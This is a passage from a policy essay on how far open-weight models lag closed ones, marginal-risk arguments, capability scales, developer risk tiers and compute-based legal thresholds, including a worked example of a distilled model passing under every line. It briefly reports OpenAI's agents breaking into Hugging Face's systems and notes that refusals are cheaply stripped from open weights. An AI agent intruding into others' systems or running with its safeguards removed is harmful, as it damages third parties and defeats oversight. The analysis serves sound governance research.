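Epoch AI measures the gap with its own index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the scores on many random resamplings of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. The average gap was four months, or six months when Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher.

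Two models in Epoch's data show how sensitive the strict rule can be to small differences in score. GLM-5.1 came out in April 2026 with a score of 149.94, eight months after GPT-5 scored 150.00. Kimi K2.6 came out two weeks later with 151.60, which is above GPT-5's score, so it was about five months behind the next model up, Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.45. A difference of 1.66 points therefore removed about three months of lag, although the uncertainty range for each open model spans roughly ten points. Because the frontier moves in jumps, a small gain changes the lag only if it takes a model past one of them, and the change can then be large.

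*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures how many hours an expert needs for the cyber tasks that models complete 50% of the time. More recently, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months on a cyber version of its index.

| Estimate | Measure | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | general index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general index | the best on each day | 4, or 6 under the strict rule |
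| UK AISI | cyber tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | length of cyber tasks | GLM-5 | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

These estimates agree better than expected, but they don't show a trend. UK AISI's figure fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch's general figure rose from three months to four. Epoch averages over every day, including the weeks before an ageing open model's successor comes out. A comparison on release day measures open models when they are closest to the frontier.

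Most of the known errors make the lag look too short. Epoch says open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Developers of closed models also hold back some of their best models. But UK AISI says it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, which would make the lag look too long.

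A past lag also doesn't establish when open models will catch up. UK AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### What a month of lag is worth

Suppose that the length of the tasks the best models can do doubles every τ months. A model that trails them by L months can then do tasks shorter by a factor of

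2^(L/τ)

If the length of tasks that the best models can do doubles every 4 months, a model that lags by 6 months is behind by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. When the best models can do ten-hour tasks, the trailing model can do tasks of about three and a half hours. If task length doubles only once a year, the same lag is a factor of about 1.4, and the trailing model can do seven-hour tasks.

A shrinking lag can therefore hide a growing difference in capability. With a doubling time of eight months, an eight-month lag is a factor of 2. If the doubling time falls to four months, a lag of only five and a half months is a factor of 2.6. UK AISI's falling lag figures might mean that open models are catching up with closed ones, or that closed models now improve more each month.

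*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. It also reports that GLM-5 lags the best closed models by 5.7 months, so GLM-5 could do tasks about half as long as those models could.

An attacker's effort can outweigh such a difference. When the researchers reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, equivalent to about ten months of progress at the measured rate. Open models may not gain as much from extra tokens, but a patient attacker with a model from last winter might still do better than the newest model did in a short test.

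A model half a year behind the frontier can also be seriously dangerous in absolute terms. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Developers had already published the fixes in Firefox's public source code, but users hadn't yet received the update. The existence of more capable models did not protect anyone whose browser was still unpatched. In such cases, the preparation time that matters is the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers, and six months' warning about open models helps only if developers use it to shorten that delay.

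### Working out what a model adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the standard framework for marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. If A stands for everything people can already use and R for the risk of some kind of harm, the marginal risk of a new model m is

R(A with m) − R(A)

They divide this estimate into six steps. For K3 and attacks on small companies, an analyst would first specify the threat, for example a criminal group that breaks into a company's network and encrypts its files. The second step is to assess the existing risk, as such groups have long done this without K3, and the third is to assess existing defences, such as software updates and backups. The fourth is to find evidence of what K3 adds to the existing risk, and the fifth is to ask how easily defenders could respond, including by using K3 themselves. Sixth, the analyst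 should state the assumptions and uncertainties.

The July assessment only partly helps with the fourth step. It shows that K3 does better than GLM-5.2 when working by itself, but not that criminals with K3 break into more companies than criminals without it. Such gaps were common in 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues found the research on most kinds of misuse insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. They did think the evidence was stronger for some misuse, for example that open image generators had already added a considerable risk of fake intimate images of real people.

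The US government took up the idea in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report compared open weights with closed models and with older technology such as web search. It concluded that the evidence didn't justify restrictions at the time, but that the government should keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. That was reasonable for the models of 2024, none of which could do what K3 did in The Last Ones. The conclusion doesn't carry over to later models, because both the models and the alternatives to them have changed.

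The comparison should include price as well as capability. On tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro solved every time, UK AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore go after about 45 times as many targets with V4-Pro. An open model can add danger this way even if a better model is already available to everyone.

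### An outdated model in a military project

Meta defended itself with a comparison of this kind in November 2024. Reuters had reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* that researchers with links to the Chinese military had used a 13-billion-weight Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool meant to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta said that any such use broke its rules, and that the role of a single "outdated" American model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI.

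The model was well behind the frontier. Epoch AI's index gives the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 a score of 105.3, compared with 126.0 for the first version of GPT-4, which came out four months earlier. But if the researchers had had nothing better, an old American model could still have given them something they lacked.

The better defence would have been that the researchers had an alternative. Two months after Llama 2 appeared, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-14B, a Chinese model of almost the same size. Epoch scores it at 112.4, well above the Llama model. So Llama 2 probably added little, except perhaps convenience, to what the Chinese military could have done by June 2024, when the researchers published their paper.

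The project also looks modest in absolute terms. The researchers trained ChatBIT on only about 100,000 military dialogue records. They claimed it outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but Reuters noted that they didn't explain how they measured this or say whether anybody was using the tool. Within days of the story, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, so it evidently thought they could be useful to a military, even if it had newer versions in mind.

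The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) says that Alibaba's team adapted the architecture of the original LLaMA, which Meta had shared with researchers earlier that year. Qwen, the alternative that makes Llama 2 look harmless, was therefore based partly on Meta's previous release. Llama 2 alone may have added almost no danger, but Meta's whole series of releases may have added a good deal more.

### The ratchet objection

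The same problem arises whenever each new model is compared with the ones before it. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds less than some small amount of risk. Each approved model becomes one of the available means with which people compare the next. If R₀ is the risk before the first release and Rₙ the risk after the nth, the additions sum to

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

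Every term in brackets can be below the limit while the total on the right grows without bound. Each small step is permanent, because nobody can recall published weights.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, five open-weight models scored 145.8, 146.5, 148.2, 149.9 and 151.6 on Epoch's general index. None gained more than 1.8 points on the one before, well within the index's margin of error. A rule that ignored differences of less than 2 points would have approved them all, even though together they gained 5.8 points in nine months. The index measures general capability, not harm, but comparing dangerous skills in the same way would present the same difficulty.

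One reply is that a government could use a fixed baseline and measure every model against what was available at the end of 2024, so that the whole increase since then counts. This is a good way to find out whether society has a growing problem, but it works poorly for deciding on a particular release, because it attributes to the latest model everything its predecessors had already made possible, and blocking that model wouldn't undo any of it.

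Another reply is that the terms in the sum can be negative, because releasing a new model lowers the risk if defenders get more out of it than attackers do. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes open releases of dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated and says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't. Delangue's argument is convincing for widely used software that somebody maintains and for companies like Hugging Face,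 which has many people who know how to run such a model. It is much less convincing for the small, weakly defended networks that K3 could attack in the test.

Under a third possible rule, a developer would publish a model only if it added little risk and also stayed below a fixed ceiling on absolute danger. The ratchet would then stop at the ceiling. NTIA's report points in this direction when it warns that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to distribute another. But a ceiling works only if every capable developer respects it, because once one publishes a model above it, the others can truthfully say that their own would add little risk.

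The objection is therefore strongest when marginal risk is the rule for all developers at once. A single developer can sensibly ask what its release would change, but the answer has to include the excuse that release gives the next developer. A regulator who can bind all developers should care about the total risk their releases add.

### Moonshot's rule

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it aims not to publish weights that would push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reports. Despite the word "absolute", this standard is relative. It sets no fixed limit on what a model may be able to do, and its effect depends on which other models the model is compared with.

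If the frontier consists of the models that anyone can download, the rule is close to a ban on adding danger. An open model could match the best of its predecessors but not surpass it. If every developer followed this version, new releases would stop raising the frontier. But if only Moonshot did, it would release its models whenever a competitor published something better.

If the frontier also includes closed models, the rule permits much more. In July 2026, Moonshot could have published a model that scored 76% on ExploitBench, more than twice the score of K3 or any earlier open model, without extending that frontier. Attackers would have gained a great deal, because the American models at that level had safeguards, while anyone with a copy of the new model could have removed any safeguards it had.

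Moonshot's behaviour fits the narrower rule slightly better. On its in-house test, the cut took K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash to just below it, though with differences this small, that could be a coincidence. The best closed models were probably already stronger than K3.1 Pro was before the cut, in which case the broader rule wouldn't have required one.

The broader rule's limit on open models also rises whenever a closed developer releases a better model, even if that model's safeguards work perfectly and attackers gain nothing from it. The rule would forbid only an open model that is ahead of every closed one, so open models could follow closed ones upwards at any distance.

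## Scales, tiers and legal lines: how capability is graded

Moonshot's rule, or any other ceiling on dangerous capability, works only if someone can judge how capable a model is. Evaluators grade models by their test scores, developers sort them into tiers in their safety policies, and laws mostly classify them by the computing power used in training. A cheap copy of a strong model can rank high under one of these methods and fall outside another.

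### Percentages and ratings

A percentage score is the share of a test's tasks that a model completes. Zero means it completed none, so a model that scores 30% on a 100-task test has completed half as many tasks as one that scores 60%. That ratio holds only for that set of tasks. If the test's makers add 100 easy tasks that both models complete, the scores become 65% and 80%, and the weaker model now has about 81% of the stronger one's score.

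Guessing distorts the ratio too. With four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%. A student model at 50% has two-thirds of the score of a teacher model at 75%, but only half as many points above guessing. Percentages also stop distinguishing models at either end of the range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the second was much more capable.

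Elo ratings, which come from chess, grade players by their results against one another. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the chance that A wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A's odds are 10^((R_A − R_B)/400), so a gain of 400 points multiplies them by ten. Two equal players have odds of 1 to 1, or 50% each. If one gains 400 points, its odds become 10 to 1 and it wins 10 games out of 11, or 91%. The same gain raises a weak player's chance of winning from 10% to 53%, and a very weak player's from 1% to 9%. The opponent can also be a task, such as a chess puzzle with its own rating, and P is then the chance of solving it.

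Some websites rate chatbots by showing visitors two anonymous answers and asking which is better. This method favours student models that have copied their teacher model's style, as crowd workers' votes did in the 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues.

### Why "half as capable" is usually undefined

Epoch's index, which the last section used to measure lag, is called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the method behind it, which Ho and colleagues developed, the predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

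score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Ho and colleagues fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

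The data don't determine the zero or the unit of this scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if we double all the capabilities and difficulties and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark. For the published index, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

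Dividing one model's capability score by another's doesn't give a meaningful percentage, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. For the same reason, 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. On the original scale, the first GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which would make GPT-4 60% as capable. On the published index, they score 125.7 and 149.6 at the same setting, which would make GPT-4 84% as capable.

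Ratios of differences are more robust. OpenAI's o1-mini is 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the original scale and 46% of the way on the index, and the two figures would agree exactly if they came from the same data. A scale on which ratios of differences are meaningful is called an interval scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the models, not how far apart they are. To say that one model is half as capable as another, we would need a ratio scale, which has a true zero as well as equal intervals.

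The share of the gap closed is a ratio of differences, so it makes sense on the ECI. DeepSeek trained one of its student models by fine-tuning Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 on R1's outputs. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the ECI and for a mock American mathematics competition.

| | Llama 3.3 | Student | R1 (teacher) | Student ÷ teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
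| ECI | 127.5 | 136.4 | 138.0 | 99% | 85% |
| Mathematics test | 5% | 51% | 53% | 96% | 96% |

The 99% figure is meaningless because, by the same calculation, Llama 3.3 had 92% of R1's capability before it was trained on any of R1's answers. The 85% figure is a fair summary. It is lower than the share for mathematics, perhaps because R1's reasoning helped the student model most in that subject, but errors of a point or two in the index could also explain the difference.

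A single number also hides specialisation. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an Alibaba model for programming, has an ECI of 113.6, almost the same as the 114.0 of Falcon-180B, an older general model. Yet it scores 84% on a test of school mathematics, while Falcon scores 54%. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their field. This is a serious limitation for derived models, because somebody who fine-tunes a model for hacking has no reason to maintain its scores in other fields. Epoch has therefore built a separate cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks. Most of these measure how well a model can construct an exploit, so the index probably underrates models that are better at finding flaws than at using them.

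The same weights can receive different grades depending on how much computing they use to answer. Epoch gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an ECI of 138.1 when it answers directly and 142.5 when it can reason at length first, and its score on the mathematics test rises from 36% to 78%. Comparing a source model with a derived one is therefore fair only if both have the same computing budget.

Grades can also change later, because Epoch fits the index to all its data at once and new results shift old scores. The old Qwen-14B scores 113.4 in the data used here and 112.4 in the edition cited in the last section. A one-point change hardly matters to a researcher, but if a law banned the release of models scoring above 113, it could change whether this model was legal to release.

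It is uncertain how well the distances between ECI scores measure differences in capability. Epoch says a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula, and a different curve could keep the order of the models but stretch or squeeze the distances between them. *Messier* (2026), which grades models using a large collection of agent tests, compares its results with the ECI only by rank. The rank correlation is 0.84 across 74 models, where 1 would mean an identical order.

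Derived models are also hard to grade because few people test them. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a general ECI, so most altered models on Hugging Face presumably don't have one. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices, makes its own capability estimates and moves the least certain ones towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month. This is sensible for a price index, but it would make an unusually strong derived model with few test results look ordinary.

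### Hours and perplexity

Time horizons are measured in hours, a more natural unit. METR, an American organisation that tests models, reports how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. Zero hours is a true zero, so we can say that one model's horizon is half another's, though the model isn't necessarily half as dangerous.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability numbers predicted METR's horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), with

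horizon = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

An extra 0.19 of capability doubles the horizon, because ln 2 / 3.69 ≈ 0.19. On the published index, Epoch's rule of thumb was about five points per doubling when the index came out. SCSP puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, which suggests by that rule that K3 can do tasks only half as long. This is far more informative than dividing the scores, which would make K3 97% as capable, although the relationship between points and horizon may have changed since 2025.

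This kind of conversion probably overstates the horizon of distilled models. Their small errors can accumulate over a long task (see the second section), and an index built largely from short questions would not capture that. Evaluators should measure a distilled model's horizon directly.

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested another measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants the industry to agree on capability thresholds, using perplexity alongside other evaluations. A developer can calculate perplexity easily, without writing new tests. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και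 δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published.

A perplexity threshold could miss large gains from reasoning in derived models. Epoch scores DeepSeek's finished V3 at 132.4 on the index and 16% on the mathematics test. R1, which DeepSeek made from the same base model by reinforcement learning, scores 138.0 and 53%. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than better prediction of ordinary text, so the threshold could have treated R1 as little different from its base model.

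### Developers' tiers

A tier describes what a model would enable someone to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. High means a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical means it creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

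In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws that are useful in practice. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. Both ratings require strong safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

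Anthropic's equivalent levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. The table paraphrases both companies' definitions.

| Level | Who would get help | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | a novice with a basic technical background | create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic CB-1 | people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
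| OpenAI Critical | an expert, or nobody if the model runs the equipment | develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new one without human intervention |
| Anthropic CB-2 | capable groups, such as moderately funded teams with expert support | cause damage far beyond past catastrophes such as Covid-19 |

The lower levels are similar, but the upper ones differ. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it could make a known pathogen on its own in an automated laboratory, but the same model might not reach CB-2 if the pathogen couldn't cause more damage than Covid-19 did.

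No single test score places a model in a tier. Anthropic combines automated tests with specialists' attempts to get dangerous help from the model and trials comparing people with and without access to it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and the leadership decides. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. It confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, after further tests. OpenAI at first lacked evidence that Astra was below the Critical threshold, and later believed that it was above it. A borderline derived model could meet one of these standards of proof but not the other.

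Critics have complained that the grading leaves too much to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, objects that the framework gives almost no detail on which evaluations decide a level, so readers have to look for them in the reports that accompany each model. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges on the companies' behalf that it can be challenging to set such thresholds and to judge whether a model has crossed them. The definitions may also change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came near the Critical level.

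Tiers are ordinal, so nobody can say whether the step from High to Critical is bigger than the step up to High, or whether High in biology is as dangerous as High in cybersecurity. A student model could therefore drop a tier by being slightly weaker than a teacher that was barely above the threshold, or stay in its teacher's tier despite being much weaker.

Unusually, OpenAI's High level in biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise with each release. An open-weight copy could be High even if ten equally capable models were free to download. This fixed baseline avoids the ratchet described in the last section, but a High rating shows little about what the latest copy adds.

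Developers grade their own models, but nobody is required to grade copies held by others. OpenAI graded a version of gpt-oss that it had fine-tuned for harm, but most distilled models have no such grade. One company's grade also doesn't bind other companies. Özcan and colleagues contrast Claude Opus 4 with DeepSeek's updated R1, which they describe as more capable on general benchmarks. Anthropic restricted Opus 4 because it might help with weapons, while anyone could download R1. Epoch's index rates the two about equally, at 139.9 and 139.7. General benchmarks don't show that R1 was equally useful for weapons, but no comparable public assessment ruled that out.

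Company tiers are also becoming part of legal compliance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

### Legal lines

Legislators mostly grade capability by training computation, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). A developer can estimate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone designs or runs a test. But it measures what went into a model instead of what the model can do.

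California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold for general-purpose models at more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

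Read literally, this definition also covers any fine-tuned copy of a frontier-scale open model, since the operations used to train the original count toward the copy's total. But the law's duties apply only to developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computation, so someone who removes a downloaded model's refusals on a rented machine has no duties under it. The heaviest duties apply only to those developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

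New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, explicitly covered distillation. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own computing cost exceeded $5 million. The bill defined distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. This definition left out student models as large as their teachers, and outsiders usually don't know how large a closed teacher model is. The duties again fell on large developers, defined as those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. A small company that only distilled other people's models would therefore have had none of these duties.

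The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the 2026 amendments adopted much of that law's wording. They appear to have removed the distillation clause along with the old definitions, but anyone relying on this should check the consolidated text. The clause would not have covered the cheapest student models anyway, because they would have cost less than $5 million.

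The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it places additional duties on providers of such models. The Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data toward this total, but doesn't mention the training of a teacher model that produced the data. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because of its capabilities or its number of users.

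The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If that figure is unknown, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. The rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but it assumes that small modifications make small differences. Yet removing a model's refusals takes almost no computation. The kind of training that made Kimi K3 so much better at writing exploits might also stay below a third, since K3 was already so large.

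Europe's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, grades derived models more directly. A company that signs it can test a model less, and need not use independent external evaluators, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are acceptable. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference on suitable benchmarks. The company must also have no reason to expect new ways of causing harm, and know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would increase the risk.

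This suits a developer that distils its own model and keeps the safeguards. An outsider who distils Claude would not qualify, even if the student model scored lower on every test, because the student lacks Claude's safeguards and the outsider doesn't know enough about Claude to use it as a reference. Wang's warning about hidden losses applies to the developer's own students too. A student that scores lower than its teacher may also be worse at recognising its mistakes, which would make it both less capable and less safe.

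An American export rule of January 2025 would have required licences to send certain model weights abroad. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Every stronger open release would therefore have loosened the control. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

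### A student below every line

An invented example shows how distillation gets round these rules. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and producing text takes about two. A closed teacher with 400 billion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^14 = 2.4 × 10^26 operations

A small company downloads an open model with 30 billion weights that another developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 2.7 × 10^24 operations. It then buys 10 billion tokens of answers from a stronger model, the teacher, and trains the open model on them. This training takes 1.8 × 10^21 operations, and the teacher used another 8 × 10^21 to write the answers. On a test of some dangerous skill, the open model scored 40 before this training and the teacher scores 80. The resulting student model scores 74, closing 85% of the gap, the same share that DeepSeek's student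 closed on the ECI.

If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $4 an hour, the company's training costs $5,000. The answers cost $100,000 at $10 per million tokens.

| Rule | Line | The student | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 10^26 operations | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |
| New York's distillation clause of 2025 | $5 million | $5,000, or $105,000 with the answers | No |
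| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 operations | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |
| EU rule for modifiers | a third of the original, or 9 × 10^23 | about 10^22 at most | No |
| Withdrawn US export rule | 10^26 operations | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |

The New York result depends on excluding the open model's original training, which would cost about $7.5 million at the same prices. Excluding that training seems the natural reading of the bill, since it counted only the cost of a model's final training run.

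Now suppose the teacher's weights leak and somebody prunes them so badly that the model scores 45. California's method still counts the teacher's 2.4 × 10^26 operations toward this damaged copy, so it is a frontier model, while the student, which scores 74, is not.

Lawmakers could add a teacher model's computation to its students' totals, but nobody could say how much of each teacher's computation to add, because almost every new model has learned something from chatbot text on the web. Capability tests would identify these students more reliably, but only if someone ran them. Of the rules above, the Commission's power to designate models is the closest to such a test, though the Commission would first have to know that a small company's model existed.

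### Graded release of open weights

Developers can also use grades to decide how widely to share a model's weights. Brammer sets out seven levels of access, and Özcan and colleagues propose choosing among them by making a model more open as evidence of its safety accumulates.

Under this proposal, most models could remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, its developer could let only vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, where they could experiment with the model without getting its weights. Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology, because a general score gives too little information about any particular threat.

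Meta tried vetted downloads with LLaMA, and the model leaked after a week. If a dishonest user leaks some of a medical archive's records, the rest can stay private, but a single leaked copy of a model's weights releases the whole model. Vetted downloads therefore need far better security than an application form and a promise not to share the weights. Özcan and colleagues hope that watermarks and better tracing will help, but these would mainly identify who leaked a copy and wouldn't recover it.

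Sandboxes are safer, but anyone who collects enough answers from one can distil the model. To prevent this, an operator would have to limit how much text researchers could take away, which would also hinder some honest work.

Özcan and colleagues also ask developers to make the weights harder to misuse. Besides unlearning, they mention training that makes a model resist harmful fine-tuning, and encryption that would let only authorised users modify it. They describe these methods as early-stage. If one worked, a model could move to a more open tier without losing capability, because its grade would depend on what someone could do with it after tampering.

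They expect that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Governments might also withhold models for other reasons. Özcan and colleagues suggest that the United States could encourage open weights up to some capability level and keep the strongest models closed to preserve its lead. This would look like a safety tier from outside, but the cutoff would move as foreign competitors progressed, so a dangerous model could become eligible for release only because China had a better one.

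## Can a grade separate serious from minor risk?

Tiers and legal thresholds treat a model just above a line as a different kind of problem from one just below it. If that is right, a regulator could decide that a distilled or damaged copy has lost enough capability to be a minor matter. The argument for such lines has four premises:

1. A model's scores track what it can really do.
2. The model's ability is what limits the harm people do with it.
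3. Harm rises steeply near some grade, so a line there separates serious cases from minor ones.
4. The grade stays valid after release.

The argument depends on all four. An accurate score would help little if attackers already had good advice and lacked only laboratory skills, and any cutoff would be arbitrary if harm rose at the same slow rate across the whole range of scores.

### Do scores track real ability?

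The best evidence that scores can separate serious from minor risk is that different tests mostly agree. Ho and colleagues' capability numbers predicted models' time horizons fairly well, and METR (2026) notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across subjects. A model that does badly on a dozen varied tests is therefore unlikely to be excellent at planning cyberattacks. Scores are much less reliable for comparing two models of similar strength or for judging a particular skill.

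One problem is that many benchmarks don't closely resemble the ability they are supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One poor match the paper describes is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions contain convenient numbers, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model handles larger ones.

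Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and without these it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a model solves 35 of 50 tasks, its score is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 57% to 83%, so the model could be on either side of a 75% threshold. The review covers papers up to 2024, so it misses most of the long cyber tasks that evaluators use now. These tasks are more realistic, but there are often fewer of them, and Kimi K3 had only ten attempts at one simulated network.

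Contamination makes scores too high. It happens when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely. A Semafor column on Kimi K3 compares benchmarks to take-home tests, on which it is fairly easy to cheat. Suppose a model can honestly solve 40% of a test's tasks but has seen the answers to a random 30% of them. It will score

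0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%

A high score on a public test is weaker evidence of ability for a distilled model than for its teacher, because the distiller chooses which questions to put to the teacher and has a commercial reason to choose ones that resemble well-known tests. In the 2023 imitation experiments, training on answers to such questions brought a student model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on one test.

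Models' skills are also uneven. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what the laboratory should do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 40% of the marking criteria, which reflected the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next experiment, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose it.

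Gamow Labs, the company behind the benchmark, ran each agent only once on each of 20 tasks, so the exact scores are uncertain. For misuse, the effect of the hints matters more than the exact scores, because an expert who can supply the one-sentence hint gets more help from the same model than a novice does. No single grade can describe how much the model helps both of them.

Someone who favours grading can reply that these problems call for better tests. Evaluators could keep their questions secret, use long and realistic tasks, and report the uncertainty. For distilled models that write code or use tools, Wang suggests also testing how they recover from their own failed attempts. These measures address contamination well and uneven skills partly, but they cost money, and few people will pay to test a stripped or distilled copy this way. For most derived models, scores can show that one model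 is far more capable than another, but not that a copy scoring a few points below a line is safely below it.

### Does ability limit harm?

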